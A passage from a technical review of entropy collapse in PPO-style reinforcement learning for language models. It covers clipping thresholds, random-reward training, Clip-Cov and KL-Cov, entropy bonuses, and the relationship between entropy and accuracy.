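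Entropy moved in the same directions with a small added penalty for leaving the reference policy. With equal cut-offs, it also fell for a Llama and an OLMo model, and when the rewards came from uneven coin tosses or a normal distribution. Sampling noise alone can't explain the fall, because noise was present in all these runs and entropy rose in the one without an upper clip. Noise can still make a policy favour one action without clipping, as with two equally good doors.

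With equal cut-offs, the upper clip had the stronger effect. One possible reason is that the upper cut-off is closer on a log scale. A probability has to rise by 0.18 on that scale to reach 1.2 times its old value, but fall by 0.22 to reach 0.8 times. Random pushes of equal size therefore reach the upper cut-off sooner. Clip-higher moves the upper cut-off to a factor of 1.28, which is 0.25 away, so the lower cut-off becomes the closer one.

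These runs are relevant to a dispute about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with random rewards and reported clear gains on mathematics for Qwen models, but little or no benefit for Llama and OLMo. If random rewards can improve a model, better scores after RLVR don't prove that the model learned from the correct answers.

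Park and colleagues propose that random-reward training mainly lowers entropy, which in turn affects reasoning. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation, in which the base model already tends to give correct answers more probability and policy gradients strengthen that tendency.

The two explanations are compatible, and each is incomplete alone. Random advantages are unrelated to the probabilities, so the unclipped gradient doesn't sharpen the policy on average, but clipping can lower its entropy. Entropy fell in all three model families, however, so falling entropy alone can't explain why mainly Qwen improved. Sharpening helps only if a model's most likely answers are usually right, and this may differ between families. Park and colleagues tracked entropy rather than accuracy in their random-reward runs, so their results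 are not conclusive.

### Clipping with real rewards

The theorem assumes a tabular policy. Park and colleagues tested whether the signs stay the same in a neural network trained with AdamW, an optimizer that carries momentum from earlier steps. They used real rewards and a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

They started with one ordinary update, so that clipping could take effect in the next. They then made four copies of everything, including the optimizer's memory and the order of the data. The second update used no clipping in one copy, only the lower clip in another, only the upper clip in a third and both in the last. They measured the entropy of all four models on the same texts and repeated the procedure for 18 combinations of checkpoint and data batch, with about 397,000 tokens in total. On average, switching on each clip changed entropy as follows:

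| | Other clip off | Other clip on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower clip | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper clip | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

The sign of each clip's effect agrees with the theorem, whether or not the other clip is active. The upper clip's effect is more than twice as large as the lower clip's, so using both lowered entropy by about 0.0009 in a single update. Because the four copies differed only in their clipping, this is the most direct evidence that clipping itself causes the changes.

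Real rewards also lower entropy over a training run. With these rewards, removing the upper clip gave higher entropy than standard clipping, and removing the lower clip gave lower entropy. But even without the upper clip, entropy fell over the run, whereas it had risen with random rewards. Clipping can therefore slow or speed up the decline, but it is not the only cause.

To see whether this affects performance, Park and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and sampled 32 answers per problem. *Mean accuracy* is the average share of correct answers, and *pass@32* is the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The table shows both scores averaged over four sets of problems, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

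| | Pass@32 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both clips at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper clip let the model solve more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but it didn't make a typical attempt more accurate. The gain was largest on the 2024 AIME, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. On the MATH500 math problems, pass@32 fell slightly, but results varied widely between runs.

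Park and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model at 15 combinations of cut-offs, with ε_high from 0.2 to 0.3 and ε_low from 0.1 to 0.3. Across these settings, entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 on GSM8K by four measures of correlation, but mean accuracy showed no clear upward or downward trend as entropy rose. Entropy did not always change smoothly with the cut-offs. It exploded at ε_low = 0.1 for every value of ε_high, but not at ε_low = 0.15. Policies trained on the same problems and rewards can therefore differ greatly in entropy but little in how often they are right.

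Rounding can change the effect of clipping. Training software often stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and PPO calculates its ratios from these rounded values. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding makes the calculated ratio too high on average. In their measurements, tokens reached the upper cut-off more often and the lower one less often than with full precision, and both changes favour lower entropy. They also trained a model with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps. Entropy collapsed with bfloat16, but rose rapidly after they removed the rounding and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format.

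The average bias is probably too small to explain this by itself. For a token with probability 0.01, rounding can shift a single ratio by up to about 3%, but it raises the average ratio by only about 0.01%. The training run also changed both the rounding of ratios and the precision of the rest of training, so it doesn't separate their effects.

### Does clipping limit how far entropy can fall?

Petrenko and colleagues state a theorem that clipping keeps a state's new entropy close to its old entropy:

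(1 − ε_low) H_old ≤ H_new ≤ (1 + ε_high) H_old

The inequality holds if the ratio of every action, sampled or not, stays between the cut-offs. With ε_low = 0.2, entropy could then fall by at most 20% between one batch and the next.

The new entropy is at most the cross-entropy −Σ π_new(a) log π_old(a), because a distribution's cross-entropy with another is never less than its own entropy. Each π_new(a) is at most (1 + ε_high) π_old(a), so the cross-entropy, and therefore the new entropy, is at most (1 + ε_high) H_old.

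Under the lower limit, every new probability is at least 1 − ε_low times the old one. The new policy is therefore a mixture of the old policy, with weight 1 − ε_low, and some other distribution, with weight ε_low. A mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts. Since the other distribution's entropy can't be negative, the new entropy is at least (1 − ε_low) H_old.

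But PPO doesn't keep every ratio between the cut-offs. Suppose the delivery robot has only doors A and B and chooses A 90% of the time, for an entropy of 0.33. In one batch it takes only door A, with good results, and repeated updates on the batch raise A's probability to 99%. A's ratio is 1.1, which is within the cut-offs, so PPO never clips it. B's probability has fallen from 10% to 1%, a ratio of 0.1, but B is not in the batch, so its ratio never enters PPO's objective. Entropy is now 0.06, far below the supposed minimum of 0.26.

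The same gap exists in language models. At each position of an answer, the objective includes the probability ratio of the sampled token, but not the ratios of the many thousands of other possible tokens. Even for the sampled token, clipping removes the gradient only after the ratio has crossed the cut-off. A large step can move the ratio well past the cut-off, and the clipped term then provides no gradient to bring it back. Updates for other tokens can move the ratio further because they change the same weights, and so can the optimizer's momentum.

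Small learning rates may keep most ratios close to 1, so the inequality may hold for many states. Even then, it wouldn't prevent collapse, because a fall of 20% per batch removes more than 90% of the entropy in eleven batches. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training despite clipping.

They also use the inequality to explain clip-higher, since a larger ε_high allows entropy to rise by more than it can fall. But a wider limit doesn't by itself make entropy rise. Park and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because they identify the updates that clip-higher restores, most of which reinforce unlikely tokens.

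### Keeping the gradients that PPO removes

If clipping affects entropy by removing updates, restoring some of those updates should allow finer control. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CE-GPPO*, give tokens beyond the cut-offs a limited gradient instead of none. A token's contribution to the gradient is F Â ∇log π(a|s), where the weight F is

- β₁(1 − ε) for tokens that the lower clip would remove,
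- β₂(1 + ε) for tokens that the upper clip would remove,
- the ratio ρ for all others.

Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero gives ordinary PPO. With ε = 0.2, β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 1, the two restored weights are 0.4 and 1.2. Because the weights no longer grow with the ratio, they limit each token's effect on an update, but they don't limit how far the ratio can move over many updates.

The results support the claim that the two clips have opposite effects on entropy. Entropy fell faster when Su and colleagues restored more of the gradients beyond the lower cut-off, and more slowly when they restored more of those beyond the upper cut-off. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose early in training, but its accuracy did not clearly improve. The best setting for that model was β₁ = 0.75 and β₂ = 1, which kept entropy more stable. With this setting, the model scored 66.0% on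 the 2024 AIME, compared with 59.7% for GRPO with clip-higher and 55.3% for standard GRPO.

Restoring gradients is not always safe. When Su and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using CISPO, another algorithm that keeps a gradient for every token, entropy dropped rapidly late in training and accuracy fell sharply. CISPO and CE-GPPO both limit the weights, but they treat the two cut-offs differently. For example, when a bad token's probability has already risen too far, CISPO weakens the correction, while CE-GPPO keeps PPO's full correction.

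Su and colleagues also tried the usual entropy bonus. With standard GRPO, entropy ended near 0.06. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 slowed the fall, but entropy ended at about the same value. When they tripled the coefficient to 0.003, entropy exploded and accuracy dropped substantially.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, instead make the cut-offs depend on the token's current probability. Their upper cut-off gives unlikely tokens more room to rise and likely tokens less. One form sets ε_high = β + απ, with a negative α, where π is the current probability. A token that starts at π_old can then rise to

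π_old (1 + β) / (1 − απ_old)

before the upper clip acts. Take β = 0.4 and α = −0.4 as an illustration. A token at 0.01 can rise to about 0.014, while a token at 0.9 now stops at about 0.93. The fixed cut-off in DAPO's example would never have stopped it. In their experiments, this kind of upper cut-off made entropy rise steadily. A similar rule for the lower cut-off, which allows stronger punishment of unlikely tokens, made it fall steadily.

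Chen and colleagues use the two rules to control entropy on a schedule. One schedule raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. In another, they let entropy fall to a fifth of its starting value, switch to the rule that raises it, and switch back when entropy passes a ceiling that falls over time. Petrenko and colleagues built a simpler controller, ADAPO, which compares entropy with its starting level after each round. It multiplies ε_high by 1.05 if entropy is too low and by 0.95 if it is too high, keeping ε_high between 0.2 and 0.32. Entropy stayed steady throughout training, and the models scored higher than with DAPO's fixed cut-offs.

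The benefit of such plans depends on the model. A Qwen model specialized in mathematics scored 33.1% on the 2024 AIME with the plan that raises entropy and then lowers it, compared with 30.5% with clip-higher and 24.4% with standard GRPO. A general Qwen model of the same size scored 17.0%, 16.5% and 15.9%, respectively. On the 2025 AIME, the general model did slightly worse with this plan than with standard GRPO.

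## What have experiments on reasoning language models found?

When researchers train language models on mathematics or programming with PPO-style algorithms and no entropy bonus, entropy usually falls close to zero early in training. Researchers disagree about whether this limits what a model can learn. Some argue that gains in accuracy use up entropy, so a model stops improving when none is left, while others point to models that have nearly the same accuracy despite very different entropies.

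### The entropy–accuracy curve

The first view comes mainly from Cui and colleagues. They trained eleven base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used GRPO and several related algorithms, with both clipping thresholds set to 0.2 and no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, these figures had reached 94% and 93%.

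Within each run, accuracy R on test problems closely followed the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

where H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the run. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at a typical position. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so the curve predicts a maximum accuracy of b − a.

Suppose a model starts with an entropy of 0.5 and an accuracy of 20%, and reaches 35% when its entropy has fallen to 0.1. These two points give a = 0.28 and b = 0.66, so the predicted accuracy at zero entropy is about 38%, only three percentage points higher.

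Cui and colleagues tested such predictions on the Qwen2.5 models by fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicting accuracy for the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms gave the same curve for the same model and data, and a and b changed smoothly with model size.

This is good evidence that early training predicts later training under a fixed training setup, but weaker evidence that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, and a curve with two free parameters can fit many such pairs. To test whether the loss of entropy is necessary, researchers need to keep entropy from falling and measure accuracy. Cui and colleagues limit their claim to training without such intervention, and note that other researchers saw different patterns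 with other starting models or with data from another policy.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues then intervened themselves. Since a small share of tokens has a far higher covariance than the rest, they proposed two methods that act only on those tokens. Both give every token y in a batch the score

(log π(y) − average log π) × (Â − average Â)

*Clip-Cov* removes the gradients of two tokens in every 10,000, picked at random from those with scores between 1 and 5. *KL-Cov* adds a penalty on the highest-scoring tokens for moving away from the policy that collected the data. It affects 20 tokens in every 10,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and two in every 10,000 for the 32-billion one.

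The likely tokens in good answers that Cui and colleagues emphasize can hardly reach a score of 1, while unlikely tokens in bad answers easily score higher. The average log-probability of sampled tokens is about minus the entropy, so at an entropy of 0.3, even a token with probability 1 is only 0.3 above the average. With eight answers per question, GRPO's advantages can't exceed about 2.6, which limits that token's score to about 0.8. An unlikely token in a bad answer, with a probability of 0.02 and an advantage of −1, scores 3.6.

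At low entropy, Clip-Cov therefore mainly protects unlikely tokens from being penalized, much as PPO's lower clip does. Measurements in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* are consistent with this. For five of the six algorithms it compares, the top 1% of tokens in wrong answers accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance in those answers. In correct answers, the top 1% accounted for at most 13%.

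The scores below are percentages from *Recipe* (2025), a page about the two methods in the documentation of the training library verl. The last column is the plain mean of the scores on seven mathematics tests, and it differs from the published averages by up to 1.3 points.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 39.1 |
| with clip-higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 39.8 |
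| with Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 41.7 |
| with KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.2 |
| with clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 46.5 |
| with Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.6 |
| with KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 |

The gains are modest for the smaller model and larger for the bigger one. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high, and KL-Cov was more accurate. That doesn't fit the original curve, on which higher entropy means lower accuracy. Cui and colleagues also report seeing no relationship between the entropy level they imposed and the model's performance.

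Later comparisons are less favourable. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and measured mean accuracy over 64 attempts per question on five tests. GRPO and Clip-Cov both scored 45.0%, and KL-Cov scored 43.5%. Removing the gradients of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages scored 44.9%, so selecting tokens carefully did not improve mean accuracy in this experiment. Clip-Cov did have the highest pass@64, at 75.8%, compared with 71.3% for GRPO and 73.1% for the random method.

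Clip-Cov can also fail outright. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000, and never recovered. Its answers ran to the maximum length, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95% to 1%. When every answer to a question is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so neither the rewards nor Clip-Cov has any effect. Most updates around the time of the failure were of this kind. With only one run per method, we can't tell how often this happens or whether Clip-Cov started it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of many training runs, concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

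### Why a plain entropy bonus is hard to use

Cui and colleagues tested an entropy bonus, a seemingly simpler remedy that works well in many robot and game tasks, on a language model. They tried four coefficients. The two smallest, 0.0001 and 0.001, had little effect. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. At 0.01, entropy exploded.

The size of the vocabulary explains much of this sensitivity. Suppose one of N possible tokens is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. With a single decision, the resting point is a softmax, so the good token's probability is exp(1/τ) / (exp(1/τ) + N − 1).

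| Temperature | Probability with 10 actions | Probability with 150,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | over 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 0.08 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 0.5% |

Every temperature in the table is safe with ten actions, but with 150,000 tokens the policy goes from nearly always right to mostly wrong as the temperature rises from 0.06 to 0.10. Each bad token is very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability exceeds that of the good token. A single token also rarely decides the whole reward. If the right token earns only 0.1 more reward than the others, the same change happens between 0.006 and 0.010.

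Entropy bonuses do more harm in long answers because, as *TRE* (2026) points out, one wrong token can ruin all the reasoning after it. If the bonus adds a 0.1% chance of such a token at each position, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. In the paper's experiments, an entropy coefficient of 0.0001 helped at a horizon of 32 steps but not at 512.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, gives a bound on the reward that a policy can lose. It applies to a tabular softmax policy at a near-resting point of the objective with entropy in the return. If each question has a single best answer, the part of the bound that comes from entropy is

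τ × T × log N

where T is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this is about 11,900τ. Rewards here range from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless τ is below about 0.00008. This is a worst case, and a real policy may lose much less. The bound does become smaller when there are many good answers, and Shen tested that prediction in an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

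In an *entropy explosion*, the opposite of collapse, entropy rises until the model produces mostly nonsense. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows a run with a coefficient of 0.05 in which the policy became uniform over the whole vocabulary, the highest possible entropy. The paper attributes the risk to pressure from the large number of unlikely tokens. At least 140,000 of 150,000 tokens must have a probability below 0.0001, and the entropy gradient pushes all of them up. In a tabular policy, the push on each token's logit is also multiplied by its probability, so the pressure is weaker than this count suggests.

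GRPO can make an entropy explosion self-reinforcing. As random tokens ruin more answers, more groups contain only wrong answers, which all get zero advantage. The reward no longer counteracts the entropy bonus on those questions, so a bonus that looked harmless while the model still solved some problems can raise entropy further.

### Adaptive coefficients

A fixed entropy coefficient may also not suit a whole training run. Shen trained a model with GRPO and a constant bonus, and entropy was stable until about step 200, then fluctuated sharply while accuracy levelled off. Shen's method, AEnt, calculates entropy only over the model's most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, so the bonus no longer rewards spreading probability over tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens. AEnt also raises the coefficient when this restricted entropy falls below a chosen range and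 lowers it when the entropy rises above it. AEnt scored higher than the baselines on several mathematics tests.

Jin and colleagues used a simpler rule from earlier work by He and colleagues. The bonus is active only when entropy is below a target. At each step, its coefficient rises by a fixed amount if entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount otherwise. Mean accuracy was 45.4% with a target of 0.37, the model's entropy before training. It was 43.1% with a target of 0.2, which is lower than GRPO's accuracy without a bonus.

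Adaptive methods therefore avoid the need to choose a fixed coefficient, but they require a target entropy, which is also difficult to choose. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), which argues for adaptive coefficients, finds that a model's starting entropy varies greatly with the base model, the training data and the sampling temperature, so a target that suits one run may not suit another. Because an adaptive rule adjusts the coefficient to reach the target entropy, the resulting temperature depends on the programmer's target as well as on the rewards.

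Some comparisons may underrate the plain entropy bonus because they give it a very small coefficient. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses 0.001 for its baseline, a value at which Cui and colleagues saw little effect on entropy. But their stable run at 0.005 did no better in accuracy. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and describes their role in language-model training as unclear.

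### Does entropy predict accuracy?

Jin and colleagues' run with a target of 0.37 directly tests whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO, whose entropy collapsed to 0.018. A model can therefore improve greatly and still end with about as much entropy as it started with. The difference in accuracy between the two runs is small, so this is better evidence that collapse is unnecessary than that it is harmful.

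Jin and colleagues' wider comparison of 19 trained versions of the model, with final entropies from 0.015 to 0.88, shows the same pattern. Calculated from their results, the rank correlation of entropy with mean accuracy on the five mathematics tests is −0.06, and with pass@64 it is 0.72. The versions with the lowest and highest entropy scored 42.3% and 42.7% in mean accuracy, and 67.7% and 73.5% in pass@64.

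Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the clipping limits. The pattern can arise, for example, if one model solves each question on half of its attempts, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a mean accuracy of 50%, but with 64 attempts per question, the first solves practically every question and the second still solves only half.

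Experiments with partial answers suggest that real models behave somewhat like this. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) restarted two Qwen3 models from different points in their own answers, using 20 problems per model. Correct answers were harder to reproduce from stretches where the model had been uncertain, and wrong answers tended to stay wrong from stretches where it had been confident. Lower entropy can therefore make correct answers more reliable but mistakes harder to escape, and the two effects may cancel out in mean accuracy.

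The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues trained models only on mathematics but also tested them on programming and instruction following. Higher entropy went with lower mean accuracy in programming (rank correlation −0.89) but higher mean accuracy in instruction following (+0.63).

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* offers an explanation for the weak overall link: average entropy mixes different kinds of uncertainty. If p is the share of correct answers, then

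average entropy = p × (entropy in correct answers) + (1 − p) × (entropy in wrong answers)

The paper finds higher token entropy in wrong answers than in correct answers to the same questions. It compares the two in 12 trained models, and in ten of them the difference is larger than statistical noise.

This alone can make entropy fall as accuracy rises. If entropy is 0.2 in correct answers and 0.4 in wrong ones, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers average entropy from 0.32 to 0.24, although neither kind of answer has become less varied. Some of the fall that Cui and colleagues measured may be harmless in this way. But this effect can't explain most of a collapse to nearly zero, which requires entropy to fall within correct answers too.

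The same paper trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six algorithms, and the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. At the smaller size, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy. An algorithm called GTPO drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the MATH500 problems on a single attempt, compared with 64% and 72% for GRPO. The exact rankings are unreliable because each algorithm was run only once at each size, all on one model family, and a single AIME problem changes the score on that test by 3.3 points.

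GTPO's pass@64 was 86% and 90% at the two model sizes, while GRPO's was 93% at both. The paper also groups correct answers by mathematical strategy and calculates the effective number of strategies. Training reduced this number for every model, and GTPO reduced it the most at each size, to about 84% and 86% of the original. Models that kept more strategies generally had higher pass@64, but this comparison has only five or six models at each size.

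The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. Cui and colleagues' curve predicts accuracy from entropy within a single run with fixed settings. Across runs with different algorithms and settings, entropy is a poor predictor of how accurate a typical answer is, but a better predictor of how many problems a model can solve given many attempts.

### Longer training

Entropy might still matter for how long a model can keep improving, since a model that always gives the same answer to a question gets no learning signal from it. Shen proves that for a tabular softmax policy, the norm of the reward gradient is at most twice the entropy of a whole answer, so learning must be slow when that entropy is nearly zero. But whole-answer entropy adds up over tokens, so at 0.02 per token, a 1,000-token answer has an entropy of 20. The bound is then 40, too loose to imply that learning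 has slowed.

Some recent experiments link sustained entropy to longer improvement. In *ReflectRL* (2026), GRPO's entropy fell from 0.97 to below 0.03 by step 250, while the paper's own method kept entropy higher and its accuracy continued to rise. However, that method first has the model learn with the help of reflection on failed attempts, then moves it towards answering directly, which may improve accuracy apart from its effect on entropy.

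In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours, in eight successive runs. They combined clip-higher, a high sampling temperature and a small penalty for diverging from a reference policy. When progress stalled or test scores dropped, they replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and reset the optimizer's state. Scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from the model learning to put its answers in the required format.

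A plateau in one run is therefore not always the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve. But we can't attribute the continued improvement to entropy alone, because Liu and colleagues also added instruction-following data during training, penalized answers that did not end properly, sampled more answers per question and allowed longer ones. Their model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, which may explain why the reference penalty helped here, while Cui and colleagues found that it kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

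In one of their comparisons, reducing ε_low from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy but worsened results on the 2024 AIME, so higher entropy alone isn't enough. *What Broke & Why* also reports a run that kept its entropy while its accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful improvement.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to do long research tasks, builds this distinction into its training procedure. It treats a fall in entropy as a problem only if the fall lasts and the reward has stopped rising. When both happen, training restarts from the last checkpoint before the collapse, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Because both settings change at once, a recovery does not show which change caused it.

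### Collapse and overconfidence

Falling entropy also affects how well a model's probabilities indicate whether its answers are right. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token in correct and wrong answers. Before training, correct answers generally had higher probabilities. After GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed, so the model was more confident, but its confidence was a less reliable sign of correctness. Jin and colleagues call this *miscalibration*.

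They then varied the entropy coefficient. A coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, gave the strongest collapse and the worst miscalibration. Plain GRPO came next, followed by coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002. Because these runs differ in their entropy coefficient, they are stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation between unrelated training methods. But we can't tell from them whether the cause is entropy itself or something else that the bonus changes.

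This may also help explain why entropy falls more slowly later in training. If the covariance that drives the fall comes from good calibration, it should shrink as the policy's confidence becomes less predictive of correctness. The covariance did shrink in Cui and colleagues' measurements.

The gap narrowed, whereas a soft-optimal model's gap would widen on a single question. With a reference policy and a reward of 1 for correct answers, the soft-optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before normalizing. The average log-probability of correct whole answers therefore rises by 1/β relative to wrong ones, or by 10 when β = 0.1. Jin and colleagues' measurements don't test this prediction cleanly, because they average over tokens and pool many questions. Training changes which questions the model still gets wrong, and that alone could narrow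 the pooled gap.

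## Does the randomness left after training reflect values or training history?

The randomness left after training reflects both values and training history, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the final probabilities alone. Better actions usually end up more likely than worse ones, but how much more likely depends largely on how long training ran. The odds between equally good actions depend on the starting policy and on chance.

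### Training length looks like a temperature

The most favourable case for reading probabilities as values is a one-step problem with exact natural gradients, a uniform starting policy and no entropy bonus. Each step then multiplies every action's probability by exp(ηA), where η is the step size and A is the action's advantage, and rescales the results to sum to one. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the step in logarithms:

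log π_new(a|s) − log π_old(a|s) = η A(s,a) − log Z

The normalizing constant Z is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Each step therefore adds η times the difference in advantage to their log-odds. In a one-step problem, that difference is always r(a) − r(b), so after T steps

log [π(a)/π(b)] = ηT (r(a) − r(b))

This is the soft-optimal rule with 1/(ηT) in place of the temperature. For two doors that pay 1 and 0.9, it gives:

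| ηT | Log-odds | Probability of the better door | Apparent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.02 |

The first row has the same odds as the soft-optimal policy at τ = 0.1, although the training objective did not reward entropy. An observer who assumes τ = 0.1 infers the correct reward difference of 0.1 from the first policy but 0.5 from the second. Both policies rank the doors correctly, and with more than two doors the inferred ratios between reward differences would also be correct. Only the scale of the inferred differences is wrong, because it depends on when training stopped.

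*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026), which uses the same update and uniform start, points out that every action keeps a positive probability after any finite number of steps, so a policy trained this way is still random simply because training stopped.

In PPO, we can't correct the scale using only the learning rate and the number of steps, because the optimizer rescales the gradients, clipping removes some of them, and normalization divides the advantages by a standard deviation that changes from batch to batch.

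### Advantages from earlier policies add up

In a problem with several decisions, an action's Q-value changes during training because it depends on how the policy behaves later. The log-odds then add up the differences under every policy along the way:

log [π_T(a|s)/π_T(b|s)] = η Σ [Q^π_t(s,a) − Q^π_t(s,b)]

where the sum runs over all training steps t. The final probabilities therefore include the values of actions under policies that no longer exist.

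This can make even the ranking of actions wrong for a while. In the changed Left-or-Right example, Right gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while Left leads to a second choice between actions with rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose the agent starts at 50/50 in both states and trains with small natural-gradient steps. Left is worth only 0.5 at first, because the agent makes the second choice at random, so training favours Right. As the agent learns the second choice, Left becomes worth more, overtaking Right when ηT passes about 2.2. By then the probability of Left has fallen to 41%, and it doesn't get back to 50% until ηT is about 6.9. At ηT = 5, Left is worth 0.993 and Right 0.9, but the agent still goes Right 55% of the time.

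The mistake fades with further training. At ηT = 50, the log-odds of Left are 4.3, close to the 5 we would expect if the agent had made the second choice perfectly from the start.

Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that, in the limit of small steps, natural-gradient training on reward alone produces at each moment exactly the policy that maximizes total reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The weight of the penalty is 1/(ηT). At ηT = 5, the agent above therefore has the policy that would be optimal with a penalty of weight 0.2, although its training included no penalty.

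Someone who knew the starting policy and ηT could use this rule to infer rewards correctly, apart from the ambiguity that every soft-optimal policy leaves. They would have to use the penalty rather than an entropy bonus. In the original Left-or-Right example, training on reward alone leaves the agent at 50/50, while including entropy in the return would lead to 80/20.

### Plain gradients distort the size of reward differences

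The plain gradient doesn't preserve even the ratios between reward differences. It multiplies each advantage by the action's probability and by d(s), the frequency with which the policy visits the state. For a choice between two actions with a uniform start and small steps, the log-odds x after training satisfy

x + sinh x = ηT × d(s) × (reward difference)

where sinh x is (e^x − e^(−x))/2. Suppose one junction has doors that differ in reward by 0.1, another has doors that differ by 1, and ηT × d(s) is 100 at both. The log-odds are 2.69 at the first junction and 5.24 at the second. An observer would conclude that the second difference is about twice as large as the first, when it is ten times as large.

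Visit frequency has the same effect as the reward difference, because only their product appears in the equation. If the robot visits the second junction a tenth as often, its log-odds there are also 2.69. An observer can't tell a large reward difference in a rare state from a small one in a common state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes visit frequency as scaling down a state's learning rate, and leaves open whether training still finds the best policy if the starting distribution omits some states.

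With exact natural gradients, the update in a state doesn't depend on how often the policy visits it. In practice, an algorithm has to visit a state to estimate the advantages of the actions there. If it never visits the state, a tabular policy keeps its initial probabilities there, and a neural network's probabilities come from what it learned in other states.

### Two correct answers and a wrong one

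The starting policy matters most when several actions are equally good. Suppose a language model starts with a probability of 0.6 for one correct answer to a question, 0.2 for another correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The reward is 1 for either correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

As with the robot's equally good doors, exact natural gradients keep the odds between the correct answers at 3 to 1 while the wrong answer disappears, and the plain gradient widens them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rate at which the log-odds of two outcomes i and j change:

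p_i A_i − p_j A_j

Here p is an outcome's probability and A is its advantage. Both correct answers start with an advantage of 0.2, so the rate is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.08 in favour of the more likely one. The last column of the table shows the difference in value that an observer would infer between the two correct answers at τ = 0.1.

| | Correct answer 1 | Correct answer 2 | Wrong answer | Inferred difference |
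|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.11 |
| Natural gradient, wrong answer at 1% | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.11 |
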